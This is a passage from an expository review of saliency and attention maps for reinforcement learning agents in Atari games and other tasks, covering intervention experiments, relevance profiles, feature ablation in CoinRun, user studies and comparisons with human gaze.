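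| Average score on seven benchmarks | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| With OPAD | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| With GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 |

The gains suggest that training attention is useful, but the resulting maps aren't necessarily faithful. GRAD's target is the attention that accompanied the best answer, and the model may have reached that answer for another reason. GRAD also applies this target only to the last layer, where the image tokens have already mixed. Applying it to the last 16 layers or to all of them lowered the scores considerably.

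## From highlighted regions to claims about behaviour

A faithful map of a Breakout frame might show that a gap in the bricks influences the agent's action more than any other region. The agent could still be aiming the ball at the gap, using it as a landmark, or repeating moves memorised for this particular screen. Blurring the gap would change the action in all three cases. Telling these strategies apart requires a different screen, such as one with the gap somewhere else.

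### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers make 46 claims based on the maps. All 46 treat the highlighted area as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain what the agent is doing. Only three of the 46 claims are accompanied by an experiment.

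| Kind of map | Claims | Explain behaviour | Come with an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur and similar alterations | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object removal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Two of the three experiments are Annasamy and Sycara's, one with an extra pellet and one with an upside-down triangle of ships. The third concerned a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned why it should surface when oxygen is low. The researchers let it play several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

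The nine attention claims, including the one about trip-wires in Space Invaders, come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. Mott and colleagues did run an experiment in which they pasted a fish into Seaquest, but it tested none of these claims.

The 7 per cent share of claims that were tested depends heavily on one paper, because Yang and colleagues made 17 of the 46 claims, including the one about the Enduro agent recognising dawn. The share of papers that tested at least one claim is also low, at two of 11.

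Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\;\text{resulting in}\;\{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

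For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel through them, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. To make a claim in this form, the researcher has to name a behaviour, which anyone can look for without the map.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

A game draws each frame from a record of its state, such as the position of the ball and which bricks remain. Most saliency methods alter the frame after the game has drawn it. Blurring the ball leaves that record unchanged and creates a picture that no state of the game would produce. The network never trained on such pictures, so its response to one may reveal little about how it normally plays.

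Changing the game state avoids this problem because the game then draws a valid frame. The change also affects play, since the agent could hit a fish added to the game state but not the one pasted into the Seaquest image.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept the claim is about, as when the whole brick wall, including its tunnel, moves sideways. A "fat-hand" change also disturbs that concept, so the result is hard to interpret. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position. The same change can be semantics-preserving for one claim and fat-hand for another.

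The tests used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the state. The agents were trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, and had no recurrent memory. In Breakout, the tunnel was highly salient in the original frame. Its saliency fell when the researchers moved the bricks left and rose when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed salient wherever it was.

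The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location, so the map did not support a general claim about tunnels. However, Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in the altered frames, not where the agent sent the ball. Their test refutes the inference from the map but does not show that the agent never aims at tunnels.

The second test did measure how well the agent played. In Amidar, a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or memorised which move to make at each score. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

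All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. For object-removal maps, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and even the highest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, but in its table of p-values only the 0.041 correlation, for the frozen score, is insignificant.

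The map correctly highlighted the score, since changing the score did change how the agent played. The steady highlight may even be faithful, if the agent depended on the score whatever its value. But the map did not show what the agent would do at a particular score, or whether a given change would kill it.

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues checked a pattern they had noticed in Amidar. Enemies looked more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, so a negative number means that closer enemies were more salient.

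| Enemy | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved | Object removal, ordinary play | Object removal, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

In the blur maps from ordinary play, closer enemies were more salient in all five cases, and each correlation was statistically significant, even though the paper reports no correlation for any kind of map. When the researchers set the distance themselves, only the first enemy still showed an effect, and it was weak. Closeness probably coincided with something else that raised saliency, such as the part of the maze the player was in. Because the first enemy was salient most often, it supplied the most data, and the test could have missed equally weak effects for the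 others.

These results support the need for experiments more strongly than the paper's own summary does. Someone watching the blur maps would have seen a real pattern, and a correlation over 1,000 frames would have confirmed it, but their explanation of the pattern would probably still have been wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. They did not test attention maps in these experiments.

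### Comparing many agents through training

Beylier and colleagues designed their method to answer such criticisms. They track each object's total relevance through training, compare agents that differ in one respect, and check the differences in relevance against the agents' behaviour.

The number for each object comes from two rounds of relevance propagation. The first round divides the network's output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, and the method keeps the set S of neurons that account for 90 per cent of the total. The second traces each of these neurons back to the pixels. The profile value of object o is

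$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R^{(k)}_p(x),$$

where X is the set of frames, R_k is the relevance of neuron k, and the last sum adds up the neuron's relevance over the object's pixels. For example, suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels receive half of the first neuron's relevance and a fifth of the second's. In that frame, the ball scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Beylier and colleagues call the result attention, although their agents have no attention layer.

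A sum over pixels favours large objects. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its share of the total even in untrained networks. Comparing agents on the same frames largely removes this bias.

#### Bricks and the replay buffer

The first study compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. The researchers trained ten agents per algorithm on each of four Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their focus from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their results had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of the relevance, compared with about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO. This difference could not have been inferred from the results alone, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points.

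Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which cover about as many pixels as the bricks. None of the four algorithms did measurably worse, so the unfamiliar colours alone cannot explain the drop in scores.

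They also looked for the cause. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample repeatedly, so rare brick patterns can come up many times in training. Enlarging the buffer raised the bricks' share from about 25 to 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. This effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each buffer size was tested with only three agents.

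This is much better evidence than a single map. The profiles showed which agents relied on the bricks, the recolouring confirmed it, and changing the buffer altered the profile and, in DQN, the behaviour. But this evidence doesn't show what the agents used the bricks for, because an agent that aims at tunnels and one that has memorised brick patterns could both fail when the colours change.

#### Two balls in Pong

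The second study varied the reward and kept the picture almost the same. In ordinary Pong, the agent gains a point when the ball gets past its opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. Another version added a second ball that had no effect on the reward. In a third version, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed.

Across 50 agents per version, most of the attention on the balls went to the first ball when only that ball mattered, and to the second when both did. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention. During training, agents in all three versions focused first on the score displays, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and finally on their own paddle as their scores improved.

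*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) describes a test of whether such profiles predict behaviour. Both balls reach the agent's side at the same time but more than a paddle's length apart, so the agent can hit only one. In the later study, 20 agents per version each played 100 such trials. They mostly hit the ball that had received more attention, and agents trained with the worthless ball sometimes hit that ball. Swapping the balls' colours in training did not change these preferences.

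The profile thus predicted a choice the agents had not faced in this form during training. Some hits on the worthless ball may have been accidents, but they fit the attention it received. The test compares groups of agents that differ in their rewards, and the reward could have produced both the attention to a ball and the hits on it, so the test doesn't show that the attention caused the hits.

#### A simulated arm

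In the third study, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. They received images and proprioception, which is information about the arm's own joints and muscles. In one task, the agent had to reach for a joystick and park a toy car. Proprioception became more important while the agent was learning to reach, and vision became more important once the reward depended on where the car ended up.

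In the other task, a display showed which of four coloured buttons to press. The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this was because the buttons never moved, so an agent could learn where they were and press them without looking. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres, and these agents attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group).

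The explanation has weaker support here than in Breakout, because the agents with fixed buttons had mastered their task, scoring 76.4 on average, while those with moving buttons mostly had not, scoring −4.5. A more direct test would move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and check whether they still press where the buttons used to be. With gradient maps, the average difference was in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

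The Atari and Pong findings were more consistent across saliency methods. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks in all four kinds of map, and the preferred ball in each version of Pong stayed the same. The amounts varied more. In the Pong games, gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps put over 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects. The first three also gave more importance to the agent's displayed score, possibly because saliency from the nearby paddle spread onto it. A percentage from one method is therefore hard to interpret alone, even if the differences between agents are stable.

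The method also needs a list of labelled objects, and anything missing from the list gets no score. A Pong player needs distances and speeds, but these are hard to label because they don't correspond to any single set of pixels.

### Editing the network

A researcher can also test an explanation by changing the network. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws, enemies and pits. Researchers trained a PPO agent without memory on this game and used integrated gradients to trace its value estimate back to a middle convolutional layer. They grouped the layer's channels into a few features, including one that responded to buzzsaws and another that responded to enemies moving left.

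If the buzzsaw feature is how the agent detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave its other skills intact. The researchers edited the weights in one copy of the agent so that the next layer no longer received that feature, and removed the feature for left-moving enemies from a second copy in the same way. They tested each copy on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

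| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The edits had the predicted effects. Failures from other causes barely changed, apart from some extra collisions with right-moving enemies, which may have just turned round. The experiment also links the value estimate to behaviour, because the researchers found the features through the value estimate and the edits changed what the agent did.

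The edit also showed that the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, compared with 12.76 per cent after the edit. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the highlighted feature did not include, and a map alone could not have shown how much was missing.

How well the method worked depended on how the agent had trained. When an agent had trained on only 100 fixed levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and the features that contributed to the estimate picked out irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated far fewer of this agent's features as interpretable than those of agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest that maps are hardest to interpret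 in agents that have memorised their levels, where a reliable explanation would be most useful.

### Whether maps help people understand an agent

Most people who see a saliency map will not run experiments on the network, so what they conclude from the map also matters. Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students to judge which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, first from plain videos and then from the same videos with saliency maps. One of the agents relied on the planted hint pixels.

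| | Chose the sound agent | Chose the flawed agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The maps clearly pointed some students to the flaw, and about two thirds of them then named the hint pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information. However, the sound agent gained only seven votes. All the students saw the plain videos first, so there was no separate group to show how much a second viewing alone would have helped. The flaw was also easy to spot on a map, because it was a row of dots plainly unrelated to the game. A misleading cue that looked like part of the game would be harder to spot.

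*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) reports a larger study, in which 124 participants with no background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each turn, the agent had to attack one of four targets. One group of participants saw saliency maps. Another saw reward bars, which showed how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Afterwards, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

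People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, taken as a whole, also differed significantly from those who didn't (p = 0.012). For saliency maps, the difference was only marginal (p = 0.086). The maps may still have helped with particular points. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, ten had seen maps.

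Participants also predicted the agent's next target 14 times, and here the explanations gave no consistent advantage. In some situations, every group did no better than guessing. In three others, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best, apparently because a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" gave the right answer and the extra information hindered participants. People saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so the maps could help only if people learned something from them that applied to later turns.

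Other prediction studies had similar results. Iyer and colleagues found that object saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what a Ms. Pac-Man agent would do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested relevance maps of image classifiers. The maps helped people learn about some of the features the network was sensitive to but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

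This difference is understandable. A map can expose a cue that should not matter, and seeing the hint pixels light up is enough reason to distrust the agent. Predicting an action also requires knowing how the agent responds to the highlighted object. A highlighted ghost in Ms. Pac-Man doesn't show whether the agent will flee from it or chase it.

The choice of frames also matters, because each map explains only one frame. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compares clips chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm with clips sampled evenly from the agent's games, and asks people to rank the agent's priorities. Some newer studies test explanations that show more directly how the action depends on the input. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows people an altered game image and the different action the agent would take in it. *ReShap*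 (2026) replaces the map with a policy simple enough for participants to work out the agent's action by hand.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared blur maps of PPO agents in six Atari games with the gaze of expert players. Agents and experts reach different parts of a game, so the researchers trained a network on eye-tracking recordings to predict where an expert would look in the agents' frames. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with the experts' real gaze, so they were an imperfect substitute for it.

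The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Agreement with gaze and game score both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.813, but any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. A comparison of finished agents from several other learning algorithms is more informative. Across five games, the correlation between their scores and their agreement with gaze averaged 0.631.

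None of this shows that the maps are faithful, since an agent may use cues that people never look at. An untrained network has no strategy, yet its maps already agreed somewhat with human gaze, presumably because both favour objects that stand out. A faulty method that always highlighted the ball would agree better with human gaze than a faithful map of the agent that relied on hint pixels.

Guo and colleagues' experiments show that a map's agreement with human gaze can change because the agent has changed. They trained agents with different discount factors, and the maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9999, where distant rewards count almost fully, the Breakout agent's map centred on the number of lives left. People rarely look at that number while playing, but depending on it makes sense for an agent trained to maximise long-term reward, so the lower agreement is not evidence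 that the map was wrong.

Gaze also misses some of the information people use, since a player can remember where an enemy was without looking at it again. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second measure that penalises a map much more for missing places where people look than for highlighting places where they don't.

Comparing the agents' maps with gaze may still help to diagnose failures. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps agreed with gaze less than usual in these frames, and in one example the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that the gaze model did. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps agreed with gaze more than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted an approaching ghost, but the agent ran into it anyway. The researchers suggest that the agents in Montezuma's Revenge fail to detect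 what matters, while those in the other two games detect it but choose badly.

If that is right, the two kinds of agent need different remedies. Guo and colleagues propose using human gaze to guide training where perception is the problem, without penalising agents for attending to additional regions. They also recommend using frames where the map and human gaze disagree to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game state. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, one could remove the enemy that the map did not highlight. If the agent's action stayed the same, that would support the view that it was ignoring the enemy.
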